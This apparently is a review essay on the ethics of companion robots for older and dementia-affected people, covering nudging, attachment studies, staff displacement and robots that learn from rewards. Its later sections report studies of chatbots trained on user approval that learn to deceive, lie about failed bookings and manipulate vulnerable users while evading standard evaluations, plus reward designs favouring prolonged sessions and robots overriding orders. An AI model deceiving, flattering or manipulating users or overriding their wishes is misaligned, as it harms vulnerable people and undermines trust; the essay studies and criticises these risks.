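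Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges*, think that robots may be especially good at nudging people. A robot is in the same room as the person, can use gestures and touch, and behaves, as programmed, more predictably than a human companion. They cite some evidence that people are more likely to do what a robot asks if it shows emotion. They are mainly interested in robots that nudge people to treat others better, and they leave open when a robot may nudge people for their own good. But they distinguish positive nudges, such as praise, from negative ones, such as signs of disappointment. They warn that a robot which repeatedly asks someone not to smoke may just make that person angry and then be ignored.

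Sorell and Draper describe a negative nudge that ACCOMPANY tried, in which a simple face on Care-O-bot's screen could show "displeasure" when the user was impatient or too insistent. The designers wanted to help isolated people keep up their social skills, and Sorell and Draper think this might benefit users even if they don't like it much.

Unlike smaller plates, this nudge can work by deceiving people. Someone who knows the face is only a signal can treat it like a warning light, but someone else may think she has hurt the robot's feelings. Because deception can interfere with her autonomy, the face could be paternalistic for her even though it leaves all her options open.

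Borenstein and Arkin describe three ways to set up a robot's nudges. The user can choose them (opt in), the robot can nudge by default until the user turns it off (opt out), or the user may have no means of turning it off ("no way out"). An opt-out default helps people who would never get round to setting up medication reminders. But users can opt out only if they can remember that the setting exists, find it and understand it. Many people with dementia can't, so in practice an opt-out default leaves them no way out.

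### A robot that works out what someone wants

The discussion so far assumes that a robot can either obey a person or overrule them. It might instead try to work out what the person really wants and do that. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this choice mathematically.

In the model, a person and a robot both want the person to get what she prefers, but only the person knows her preferences. At each step she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. She sometimes orders the wrong thing. Milli and colleagues assume that the probability of her ordering a particular action is proportional to exp(*value*/*β*), where *value* is how good the action is for her and *β* measures how error-prone she is. If *β* is close to 0, she almost always orders the best option, and if it is very large, her orders are close to random.

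For example, suppose a woman is better off with tea than coffee in the evening because coffee keeps her awake. Tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0. If *β* is 2, she orders tea about 62% of the time, so a robot that always obeys earns 0.62 on average. A robot that has learned her preference brings tea every time and earns 1. Milli and colleagues call the difference, here 0.38, the robot's autonomy advantage. If *β* is 1, she makes fewer mistakes and orders tea 73% of the time, so the advantage shrinks to 0.27.

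They prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two behave identically only if she never makes a mistake. A robot can gain more in the long run with someone who makes more mistakes, but it also learns what she wants more slowly, because her orders are poorer evidence. Such a robot would therefore take longest to understand the people it might benefit most, including many people with dementia.

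A robot that interferes only to serve its owner's own goals is less paternalistic than one that pursues her health whatever she thinks. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only with the means people choose for reaching their own ends, from strong paternalists, who may also interfere with the ends. A robot that brings its owner tea because she wants to sleep is weakly paternalistic, but it is strongly paternalistic if it brings the tea because its maker thinks sleep is more important than a pleasant evening.

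A robot that sometimes disobeys can serve a person badly if its model of her preferences is wrong. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations in which the person's preferences depended on several features of each action. A robot that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot that left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

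Suppose the robot's list covers taste and sleep but not telephone calls. One evening the woman orders coffee to stay awake for her son's midnight call from Australia. The robot treats the order as another slip and brings tea, so she falls asleep and misses the call.

Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey at first, for ten orders in their simulation, and check whether each order, taken separately, fits its model. If many don't, its list of what matters to the person is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

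The model assumes that mistakes are random and preferences are fixed, and both assumptions fit dementia badly. A man who believes that he still has to go to work will make the same mistake every morning. A robot that had learned over years that Helen disliked toys would probably treat her request for a robotic cat as a mistake.

The model also assigns no value to getting one's own way. Someone who orders coffee and receives tea may sleep better and still resent it, especially if other people already decide when she gets up, what she wears and when she goes to bed. Designers could add getting one's own way to the robot's list of features, and a robot that gave it enough weight would bring her the coffee.

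## Dependence on the robot and contact with people

People may come to depend on a robot that learns their habits, and this dependence can take several forms. A man who takes his tablets only because a device reminds him needs the device, much as he needs his glasses, but may feel nothing for it. A woman who would grieve for her robotic cat is attached to it, even though she could manage well without it. Her attachment harms her only if it makes her life worse, for example if she turns down an outing so that the cat will not be lonely.

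Needing a robot and being attached to it often go together. Fortune (2023) interviewed Elicati, who had lost her husband of 65 years and wondered whether she "could have made it" through the following months without her talking companion, ElliQ. When she fell, ElliQ responded to her call by ringing her neighbour and then her daughter. Nothing in her account suggests harm, but we cannot tell from one interview whether she would have rung a friend on the bad evenings if she had not had ElliQ.

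Sherry Turkle describes a more worrying case in her book *Alone Together* (2011). Her team brought a robotic baby doll to Edna, who was 82 and lived alone, while her two-year-old great-granddaughter was visiting. Edna became so absorbed in the doll that she largely ignored the child. Turkle also describes Miriam, a 72-year-old whose son had broken off contact with her. Miriam decided that the robotic seal Paro was sad too, and comforted it. Turkle thinks such scenes should trouble people because the robot understands nothing of what it hears. Comforting Paro seems to have done Miriam no harm, but Edna lost time with her great-granddaughter. The doll was new to Edna, so it is unclear whether she would have ignored the child on a second visit.

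### Eight short lessons from Pepper

Few researchers have measured attachment over time. Van Maris and colleagues recruited 17 people in two retirement villages and analysed the answers of 14, aged 61 to 90. A humanoid robot called Pepper taught each of them about the Seven Wonders of the World in sessions of five to eight minutes, twice a week for four weeks. A hidden experimenter prompted each step of the script.

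Pepper acted emotionally in half of its sessions with ten of the participants. It spoke faster and in a higher voice and made bigger gestures to act happy, and it spoke slowly with its chin down to act sad. The other four participants met only a neutral Pepper. All fourteen participants rated nine statements about attachment from 1 to 5 halfway through, after the last session and at a final meeting without the robot.

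Five people scored low on attachment, seven medium and two high. The researchers had expected attachment to grow, but the average barely changed. The two high scorers averaged about 4 out of 5 and were already that attached at the first measurement. Both had met the emotional Pepper, but so had most of the group.

The researchers looked for emotional deception indirectly, by checking whether people saw the emotional Pepper as more of a social being. The ten people who met both versions rated it higher on this than the four who met only the neutral one, and they agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". However, the ten rated Pepper much the same after their emotional sessions as after their neutral ones, which is the better comparison because it involves the same people. With so many scales, a few differences between two small groups could easily be chance.

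In the final interviews, three participants said Pepper was emotionally deceptive, and all three found this acceptable because a robot without emotions would have been unpleasant to deal with. One said, "I guess it was deceptive, as it showed some form of emotions." Someone who can say this has probably noticed that the emotions are for show, so the question may have picked out the people who were least deceived. Four participants said they would miss Pepper, although two of them had scored low on attachment. They may have meant that they would miss the visits. (Elsewhere the researchers put the share who would miss it at 36%, which would be five people.)

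van Maris and colleagues suggest that older people may not be distressed if such a robot breaks or somebody takes it away. The study is weak evidence for this. Each participant spent about an hour in total with a robot that gave lessons, and 13 of them had a partner and said that they were not lonely. In a follow-up paper, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) concluded that there seemed to be no adequate tools for judging the ethical effects of long-term contact with social robots. They asked whether researchers should develop such tools before developing more robots.

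### What ElliQ's users report

The figures for ElliQ cover many more people than the Pepper study did. New York's Office for the Aging had placed about 750 of the 900 units it acquired, and the office reports that active users interact with the device 37 times a day for a total of about 23 minutes (Hoodline, 2026). That is an average of less than 40 seconds per interaction, so most are probably greetings, reminders and requests rather than conversations. The high count may also partly reflect how often ElliQ speaks first, which it does several times a day.

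The fullest published account of ElliQ's effects is *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), co-written by staff of the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics. It reports a survey sent to 278 users in 15 programmes, of whom 173 replied. Four in five respondents said that having the robot around eased their loneliness, 74% reported an improved quality of life, and 56% said it helped them connect to other people.

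The people who chose to answer the survey had used ElliQ on more days than those who did not. ElliQ itself presented the survey, and some users who had come to like it may have softened their complaints, as people often do when the person they are complaining about is present. The survey also did not compare respondents with people who had no robot, or compare their loneliness before and after the robot arrived.

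The most quoted figure is weaker still. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) claims a "95% reduction in loneliness" from the New York programme. This probably means that about 95% of users said they felt less lonely, not that loneliness almost vanished. The figure comes from 107 people who had kept ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who gave up in the first month. Broadbent and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials and for follow-up of the people who did not answer.

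### Who keeps a Hyodol

*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users of Hyodol, the Korean doll that plays a grandchild, in areas with few doctors. Their average age was about 81, and 93% lived alone. After roughly six months, their average loneliness score had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and their average depression score had fallen from 6.69 to 5.05 on a scale from 0 to 15. The number at high risk of depression had dropped from 92 to 51.

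The study had no control group, so the doll may not have caused these changes. The users also received home care visits. The first survey took place between December and March and the second between July and November, and many people feel better in summer. Among the 14 users whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly. The researchers conclude that the doll alone may suit people with mild symptoms, and that others may need additional treatment.

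In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) gave the Hyodol doll to 41 older immigrants. Six returned it within a week, mostly because they were too busy. After four months the other 35 could keep it for free, and 24 did. Thirteen of those 24 were in touch with their children only once every six months or less, compared with none of the 11 who gave it back. Nine of the keepers and none of the returners had a diagnosis of depression. The researchers also write that keepers spent more time alone, but their own table shows the opposite, with 13 hours a day for keepers and 19 for returners.

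The people who became fondest of the Hyodol doll tended to have less contact with their children, as one would expect whether the doll fills a gap or does harm. The study cannot show that the doll reduced contact, because the researchers do not report how contact changed over the four months. One user asked who else would entertain her like Hyodol, and whether a grandchild could do the same. Some users said the doll was better than relatives who seldom called.

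The clearest harm in this study is guilt. Some participants who treated Hyodol as a grandchild felt burdened because they could not play with it as often as it asked, and some felt sorry for neglecting it when they went out. Sparrow and Sparrow noted in 2006 that a robotic pet has to make demands, as a real one does, to hold its owner's interest, but that makers sell it on the promise that she can switch it off when she is busy. Hyodol's requests make it more engaging but also harder for a kind person to switch off.

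Of the 11 people who gave the doll back after four months, five complained about the noise. One had adored it until she noticed that "it repeats the same words" and realised it was a robot. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* describes other studies in which older people found robots that start conversations intrusive or patronising. Such annoyance keeps people from becoming dependent on a robot, but it doesn't make them less lonely.

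### Whether more talking means less loneliness

Companies and researchers often treat heavy use as a sign that a companion works. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It analyses eight months of conversations between 12 frequent users and a newer Hyodol doll with ChatGPT built in. Four of the users were older adults, four were middle-aged men on low incomes who lived alone, and four had severe disabilities.

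All three groups began by giving the doll commands, such as asking for a song. By the fifth month, users were asking how it felt and worrying about its wellbeing. The older users treated it as family, and the researchers quote the phrase "I feel lonely without you". The middle-aged men talked to it most, one about 20 times a day. Several of these men were as lonely as before or lonelier by the end, while some older and disabled users who talked to it moderately often became slightly less lonely.

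The researchers suggest that heavy use can make people more aware of what is missing from their lives, a worry Turkle had raised about companion machines in general. It is equally possible that men whose lives were getting worse turned to the doll more. A sample of twelve people chosen because they used it a lot is not enough to show which is right. Jung and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with depression falling more among users who started more free conversations with Hyodol. But people recovering from depression also tend to talk more, so the direction of cause is unclear here too.

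The largest experiment on the question used a chatbot without a body. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. At first, people using voice seemed less lonely and dependent than those using text, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. People assigned to discuss personal matters were slightly lonelier and less dependent than those who could discuss anything. People who used the chatbot more each day, in whatever form, were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialized less with other people.

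The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation, like those for Hyodol. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none. Its participants were also not mostly widows in their eighties. The trial does suggest that the same voice in a talking companion may suit a light user but not a heavy one, and that a company cannot assume people are less lonely because they use the companion for more minutes a day.

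Studies with older people and a comparison group are beginning to appear. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot for two months. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the group with the robot. The same review reports another Hyodol study in which reductions in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review from 2026, included only four robot studies, all with favourable results. A modest benefit over some weeks or months seems plausible, but there are few studies, and little is known yet about effects over years.

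### When the robot goes away

Attachment matters most when a robot breaks, a trial ends or a company closes. Sony announced in 2006 that it would stop making its robot dog Aibo, and in 2014 it stopped repairing the old ones. Former Sony engineers kept repairing them with parts from other Aibos, and a Buddhist temple near Tokyo held funerals for hundreds of the robots. The funerals show that owners were attached to their robots, but not that they thought the robots had been alive, since Japanese temples also hold services for dolls and sewing needles.

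An old Aibo could keep working for years after Sony stopped supporting it, because it did not depend on the company to run. Newer robots often depend on their maker's servers. In 2019 Jibo, a talking home robot, told its owners goodbye and explained that its servwould soon be shut down. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, a talking robot for children, ran out of money and warned parents that the robots would probably stop working. An older person who subscribes to a talking companion could lose it in the same way, or because a public programme ends. Public agencies that hand out thousands of these devices could ask the maker to guarantee notice before a shutdown and some basic functions that work without the company.

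Losing the robot may be easier or harder for someone with dementia, who may forget it within a day or look for it every afternoon. A care home can replace a broken robotic cat with an identical one, which it can't do with a real cat. But if a resident believes the cat is alive, the replacement spares her grief only because staff let her believe it is the same animal.

Researchers have had many chances to study how people react to losing a robot, because they usually take the robots back after a trial. In the Queensland trial of Paro, a robot seal, the gain in pleasure did not outlast the sessions. Some residents were angry when a session ended, but that does not show how they felt when the sessions stopped altogether. Lee, Baek and Park collected the dolls from their 12 heavy users after eight months and interviewed them. By then, at least one user had been telling the doll how lonely they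 felt without it, but the published results do not describe how the users reacted to losing the dolls.

Some researchers have ended their studies more carefully. Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph of themselves with Pepper and a number to ring if they wanted to see it again, because they thought it unethical to study attachment and then remove the robot. Lee, Yun and Park let people keep the doll. Both approaches seem better than taking a robot away from someone who will miss it, though a participant who keeps one needs somebody to repair it. Researchers who must take a robot back could at least ask the person about it a month later to gather the missing evidence.

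### Why robots might replace staff

Even a robot that nobody is attached to may leave people lonelier if it gives others a reason to spend less time with them. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that this will happen in care homes whatever the robots' designers intend. They base this on the economics of Australian homes, where staff account for 75–80% of the operating costs of providing a high level of care. Managers cannot easily raise more money from subsidies and fees, so in practice they have to hold down spending on staff. Sparrow and Sparrow therefore expect that if a robot lets each carer look after more residents, many managers will employ fewer carers.

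If robots took over care and cleaning, many frail residents would lose their only regular company, the people who wash and dress them or clean their rooms. A resident can also tell the cleaner where she wants her chair and have another person take her wishes seriously. Sparrow and Sparrow think a robot that moved the chair as she asked would satisfy the wish without giving her that respect. They accept that robots might help staff lift people or carry trays, provided that homes do not cut staff hours as a result, but they doubt that homes would resist cutting them.

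The same paper gives a reason to expect slower change. Care workers are poorly paid and cover their own food, transport and health care out of their wages, so a robot would have to be very cheap to compete. The cheap robots available in 2026 cannot do a carer's physical work, such as washing people, but a $160 robotic cat might replace the twenty minutes that somebody would have spent sitting with a restless resident. The Queensland trial had good scientific reasons to test Paro without a helper in the room, but a manager could take its results as permission to use the robot that way.

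Staffing rules could also weaken the argument. Australia later introduced a minimum amount of care, which has averaged 215 minutes a day per resident since October 2024. Time from nurses and personal care workers counts towards it, but time from cleaners and activity organisers does not. So the minimum protects staff time that robots cannot yet replace, but leaves out many of the staff whose company Sparrow and Sparrow particularly valued.

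A robot doesn't displace anyone where nobody will take the job, and the South Korean government subsidises care technology partly because it cannot find enough workers. But a shortage also depends on pay, and a ministry that has bought thousands of dolls may feel less pressure to raise wages. Inoue and colleagues found that Japanese staff felt less burdened when Paro was used three times a week. Their managers could use that relief to give residents more attention or to leave a post unfilled.

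### Robots as something to talk about

The best reply to Sparrow and Sparrow is that robots can also increase contact between people. In the New Zealand trial by Robinson and colleagues, more residents joined in conversations about Paro than about the home's resident dog, and they talked about the seal more often. Cory Kidd, Will Taggart and Turkle, who studied Paro in nursing homes in 2006, found that it encouraged social contact most when carers or researchers were willing to join in. It is less likely to do this when staff leave a resident alone with it. Paro was also new to the residents in both studies, unlike the dog in the New Zealand trial.

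Hyodol has had similar effects in some homes. Women in the 2026 study often introduced the doll to neighbours, staff and visitors. Among the Korean Americans, a woman living alone filmed herself playing with it and sent the video to relatives far away, who gave the doll their family name. One couple who found it hard to talk face to face began walking in the park with the doll in the husband's backpack. They chatted on a bench with it between them, and the wife said that they quarrelled less. The doll could help them without understanding anything and without either of them being mistaken about it. Defenders of robots have a strong case here, because the benefit is human company.

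However, these stories are about people who liked the doll enough to show it off, and ElliQ's 56% is its users' judgement. Neither group of studies measured how often relatives visited or how long staff stayed before and after the robot arrived. Homes keep staff rosters, and many ask visitors to sign in, so a trial that randomly assigned robots to some homes could collect both at little cost. It would need to run for at least a year, since relatives may visit more while the robot is new and less once they stop worrying about the resident.

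In the study by Jung and colleagues, people became less lonely while they had both a Hyodol doll and visits from home care workers. A welfare office that gives dolls to people living alone and sees the dolls' reports every day might decide that it can send someone less often, which would reduce one part of the arrangement that produced the results.

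## Robots that learn to please

People chose most of the comforting things that companion robots do. Kim Ji-hee wrote the Hyodol doll's line telling its owner that it waited for her all day, and a carer decides whether to tell Nora that her dead husband is at work. But a robot can also try different behaviours and repeat the ones that get a good reaction. Its maker then decides only what counts as a good reaction. If owners smile most when the robot says it loves them, it will learn to say so often, even if nobody at the company considered whether it should.

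### What stroking teaches Paro

Paro reportedly learns to repeat whatever it did just before someone stroked it and to avoid whatever it did before someone hit it. The makers' own account, *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* by Wada, Shibata and colleagues, supports this. It describes a "function of reinforcement learning" that gives stroking a positive value and beating a negative one. The software links these values to the seal's behaviour, so that over time the seal does more of what its owner prefers. The paper does not report how large the change is or how long it takes.

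Their trial cannot show whether the learning made anyone happier. Up to eight women at a day centre sat round a table with one robot seal for about 20 minutes, so it could hardly adapt to any one of them. Twelve women rated their mood as better after the sessions, using a scale of drawn faces, but they might have enjoyed a seal with fixed behaviour just as much.

Takanori Shibata writes in *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro* (BBVA OpenMind) that the robot seal's artificial intelligence keeps people from losing interest, so they gradually build a relationship with it. Keeping people interested is a different aim from calming them, but with Paro the two rarely conflict. The seal has a limited set of basic movements and cannot speak, so it can learn little that would hurt anyone.

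Some people stroke Paro because they think it is sad, as Miriam did. The software presumably cannot tell whether stroking is meant as comfort or approval, so a seal that is stroked whenever it cries should learn to cry more. It would then seem saddest to the people most upset by its sadness. This is an inference from the design, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Smiles and attention as rewards

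In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The designer writes a rule that scores each action, and the software gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) surveys studies that tried this with physical robots and real people. In most of them, people guided the learning, either by deliberately rewarding or correcting the robot or through reactions that the robot detected by itself.

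Akalin and Loutfi see good reasons for the method. People's needs change, and writing new rules by hand for every person takes a lot of work, while a learning robot can adapt to each one. But people are biased teachers who tend to give more praise than punishment, and less feedback as they become bored or tired. A polite resident who smiles at everything would therefore teach the robot very little about what she likes.

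Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built a joke-telling robot that learned only from smiles and laughter. It could tell three types of joke, make sounds and pull faces, or combine these. The robot used a camera and a microphone to estimate how much the listener was smiling and laughing from the punchline onwards, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and its reward was the average of the two. It tried each type of action once, then chose the type with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise picked at random.

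Twenty-four students, aged 18 to 29, each had two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose its actions at random. Over both sessions, the learning robot did not amuse them significantly more than the random one. (The paper gives a p-value of .022, which would normally count as significant, but its other figures imply about .22, so .022 is probably a misprint.) In the first session alone, the 12 students who started with the learning robot were clearly more amused than the 12 who started with the random one (a large effect size of 0.87). Weber and colleagues think that first impressions carried over into the second session. That may be right, but they made this comparison after seeing the results, and it leaves out half the data.

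The study gives modest evidence that a robot can learn within 15 minutes what makes a young person laugh. Learning this would be harder with many of the people who receive companion robots. Parkinson's disease, for example, can stiffen the face, so a robot that learned from smiles might detect no enjoyment in someone with the disease, even when they were enjoying themselves.

Designers can also reward a robot for getting attention. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* describes a robot called Mini, whose software tries to satisfy "needs" that its designers gave it, such as rest and interaction. The paper reports that Mini learned from one user's reactions to play a game when the user was nearby and otherwise to attract attention, because this brought the user over to play. Someone who has had no visitors all day might be glad of the interruption, but what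 Mini learned did not depend on whether the user wanted to be interrupted.

### A reward for talking about the past

Researchers have started to write rewards for robots that talk with people with dementia. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so for reminiscence therapy, in which a robot prompts someone to talk about her memories, in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*. In each round, the robot gains 2 points if she seems happy and loses 3 if she seems upset. It gains 2 if she is not confused and loses 2.5 if she is. It gains up to 3 for a relevant answer and loses 2 for silence. If the session ends early, it loses 200.

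In the worst possible round, the person is silent, upset and confused, and the robot loses 7.5 points. Fifty such rounds, the longest session allowed, would add up to a loss of 375 points, but the method counts each round 5% less than the one before, which reduces the total to about 139. That is less than the 200-point penalty, so the robot scores better by keeping a distressed woman in the session for all 50 rounds than by letting her leave at the start.

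Zhao and colleagues partly guard against this with a fixed rule, separate from the reward, that the robot must offer the person a choice if she stays upset or confused. They also had two nurse practitioners specialising in dementia check the patterns the software had found, such as the benefit of explaining things to a confused patient, and the nurses found them plausible. So far the robot's policy has been used only in 45,000 training conversations with a simulated patient, which cannot resent being kept talking.

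Zhao and colleagues also gave the policy to GPT-5, which followed its rules in conversation. When the patient could say no more about a topic, GPT-5 sometimes classed her as confused rather than disengaged, which they attribute to a preference for keeping the conversation going. A patient who had lost interest might therefore get another explanation.

A reward can also cover more than mood. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) describes a reward for a robot that helps a person with dementia through a task. It deducts points when the person is forgetful, confused or disengaged, and deducts the most when they are angry. It also deducts fewer points for less intrusive help, so that the person does as much as they can themselves. A robot that learned only from smiles might do everything for the person if that made them smile.

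### A song, a declaration of love and a phone call

Suppose Irene, who is 84 and lives alone, looks sad one afternoon. Her companion robot can play her favourite song, say that it loves her, or arrange a call with her daughter, who moved abroad last year. The call will make Irene cry at first, but it will comfort her for days. The scores in the table are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Action | Calm in the next ten minutes | Calm over the week | Fit with Irene's own values |
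|---|---|---|---|
| Play her favourite song | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Say that it loves her | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Arrange a call with her daughter | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The robot scores highest over ten minutes by telling Irene that it loves her. Saying this scores lower over the week because she starts to worry about leaving the robot alone, as some Hyodol owners did. It scores only 1 for her own values because she has always hated insincerity. The call scores worst over ten minutes but best over the week and by her own values.

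If the robot learns from the next ten minutes and chooses as the joke-telling robot did, it will settle on telling her that it loves her. Out of 100 sad afternoons, it would then say this on about 93, and would play the song or arrange the call on only about three each, when it happened to pick at random.

The designer could reward a mixture of calm over ten minutes and calm over the week. With these scores, the robot would arrange the call with Irene's daughter if the ten minutes counted for less than a third of the reward, play the song if they counted for between a third and a half, and tell Irene that it loves her if they counted for more than half. Irene will never see the weighting that decides which of these the robot does.

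The ten-minute score is also the easiest to collect, because the robot can read it from her face and voice. By the end of the week many other things have affected her mood, so the robot would need many weeks of records to work out the call's effect. No sensor can detect her values, so someone has to ask her. If she had told the robot not to disturb her daughter at work, the call might score only 2 for her values, and the song would be the best choice, although she would react to all three actions as before.

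Irene may come to believe that the robot loves her without anyone at the company intending it, so this may not be deception under Sorell and Draper's definition. Matthias's test, based on what makers can foresee, fits this case better, because a company that rewards a talking robot for making people smile should expect it to say whatever makes them smile, true or not.

### What language models learned from users' approval

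The best evidence on where this can lead comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated each conversation with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked, and repeated the process with the new version.

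They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and harmful behaviour appeared in each kind, within a few rounds of training:

- **Therapy:** the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- **Booking:** when the booking tool failed, the model said that it had booked the trip, or tried to put the user off travelling.
- **Advice:** when users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
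- **Politics:** it agreed with users' opinions, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers in this way, which is unrealistic. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users susceptible, describing them in their background information as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the background information did not call the susceptible users gullible.

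The researchers tried two main remedies. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model talked users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

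Standard tests of flattery and toxic language largely failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as before, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. The added safety examples improved the scores but did not make the therapy conversations much safer. A company that looked only at average scores could believe it had fixed the problem.

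Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and often accepted deceiving users for their supposed benefit. These justifications are paternalistic, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually arrives at its answer.

The main weakness of the experiments is that no real person took part. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and the researchers admit that their set-up for advice was unrealistic. They reply that the results matter as long as a few real users would reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests, but does not prove, that the training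 was the cause.

### Flattery in chatbots and companions

A milder version of the problem has since occurred with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

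People also seem to like flattery that does them no good. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. But they rated its answers better and were more willing to use it again. If Irene's companion learned from her approval, it might side with her whenever she quarrelled with her daughter.

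However, some of what looks like flattery is good manners. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review of robots built on language models and similar systems, reports that users and professionals in dementia care want such robots to have a kind tone and use appreciative language. Telling a woman that she sang beautifully is harmless even if she was a little flat, but agreeing that her daughter stole her purse could end their relationship. A robot that learns from a thumbs up or a smile can't tell these two responses apart by that feedback alone.

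### What this means for care robots

Studies have shown that physical robots can adapt to people's reactions. The evidence comes from young students laughing at jokes and from one user of the robot Mini, and the dementia-care policy has been tested only on a simulated patient. Nobody appears to have shown a care robot learning to manipulate an older person, so the concern that one could is based on the experiments with chatbots.

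The inference is reasonable for a talking companion that uses a language model and learns from its owner's approval. Many of its owners will be lonely or have some cognitive impairment, so far more than 2% might be susceptible. It also hears them every day, which gives it more information than the short descriptions in the experiments. The inference is much weaker for Paro, which doesn't use words, and for a companion whose maker never trains it on owners' reactions. A maker could, for example, use those reactions only to choose between songs. Buyers therefore need to know which reactions a device learns from and what it can change as a result.

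Researchers could test the inference directly by comparing what the same companion says to owners with and without cognitive impairment after several months. They would have to report the two groups separately, because an average over all owners could hide the pattern that Williams and colleagues found.

Some designers give people more control over how the robot learns. Automatic adaptation usually leaves caregivers out, so the dementia care system in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) lets them help choose the robot's content. Older people may want this control themselves. In a drawing study by Bossema and colleagues, described in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, they preferred to judge and approve the robot's suggestions rather than leave the decisions to it.

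Irene could still do this by telling the robot which of its three actions she would like on a bad afternoon. Once she no longer can, a caregiver will have to choose for her, and caregivers can be biased too. A daughter who finds the tearful calls exhausting may prefer the song, and night staff may prefer whatever keeps Irene quiet until morning.

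## Rules on telling people that it is a robot

Telling people that the robot is a robot is the obvious remedy for deception. It takes little effort, and they can still enjoy the robot. But someone with dementia may forget the explanation within minutes, and someone who remembers it may still comfort a robot seal when it cries. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify how often to tell people, what to tell them, and what to do if telling them makes no difference.

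### What staff say when the robot arrives

Only seven of the 26 studies in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* describe how the robot was introduced. Four of these clearly identified it as a robot. Two did not specify what it was, for example by calling it "it", and in one a caregiver presented it much like a human baby. None of the 26 reports debriefing participants afterwards about what the robot was, though some may have done so.

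People can encourage the illusion that a robot is alive even when someone has explained honestly what it is. The review lists three studies both among those in which people explained the robot's nature and among those in which they kept up the impression of life. In one, a staff member explained that the robotic seal Paro had sensors in its whiskers, but a facilitator also interpreted its behaviour as a sign that it loved the resident.

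The script for the Queensland trial introduced both Paro and the switched-off seal as companion animals and did not use the words "robot", "machine" or "toy". According to the protocol by Moyle and colleagues, the assistants drew each resident's attention to the seal's eyes, then said they would sit nearby and read a book.

The risk that residents would forget was no reason to leave out the word "robot", because the assistants repeated the script at every session. With that word included, the average resident with Paro would have heard about 26 times that the seal was a robot. The researchers may have wanted the two introductions to match as closely as possible. But we cannot tell from the trial whether Paro would still have had its small advantages if the assistants had called it a robot.

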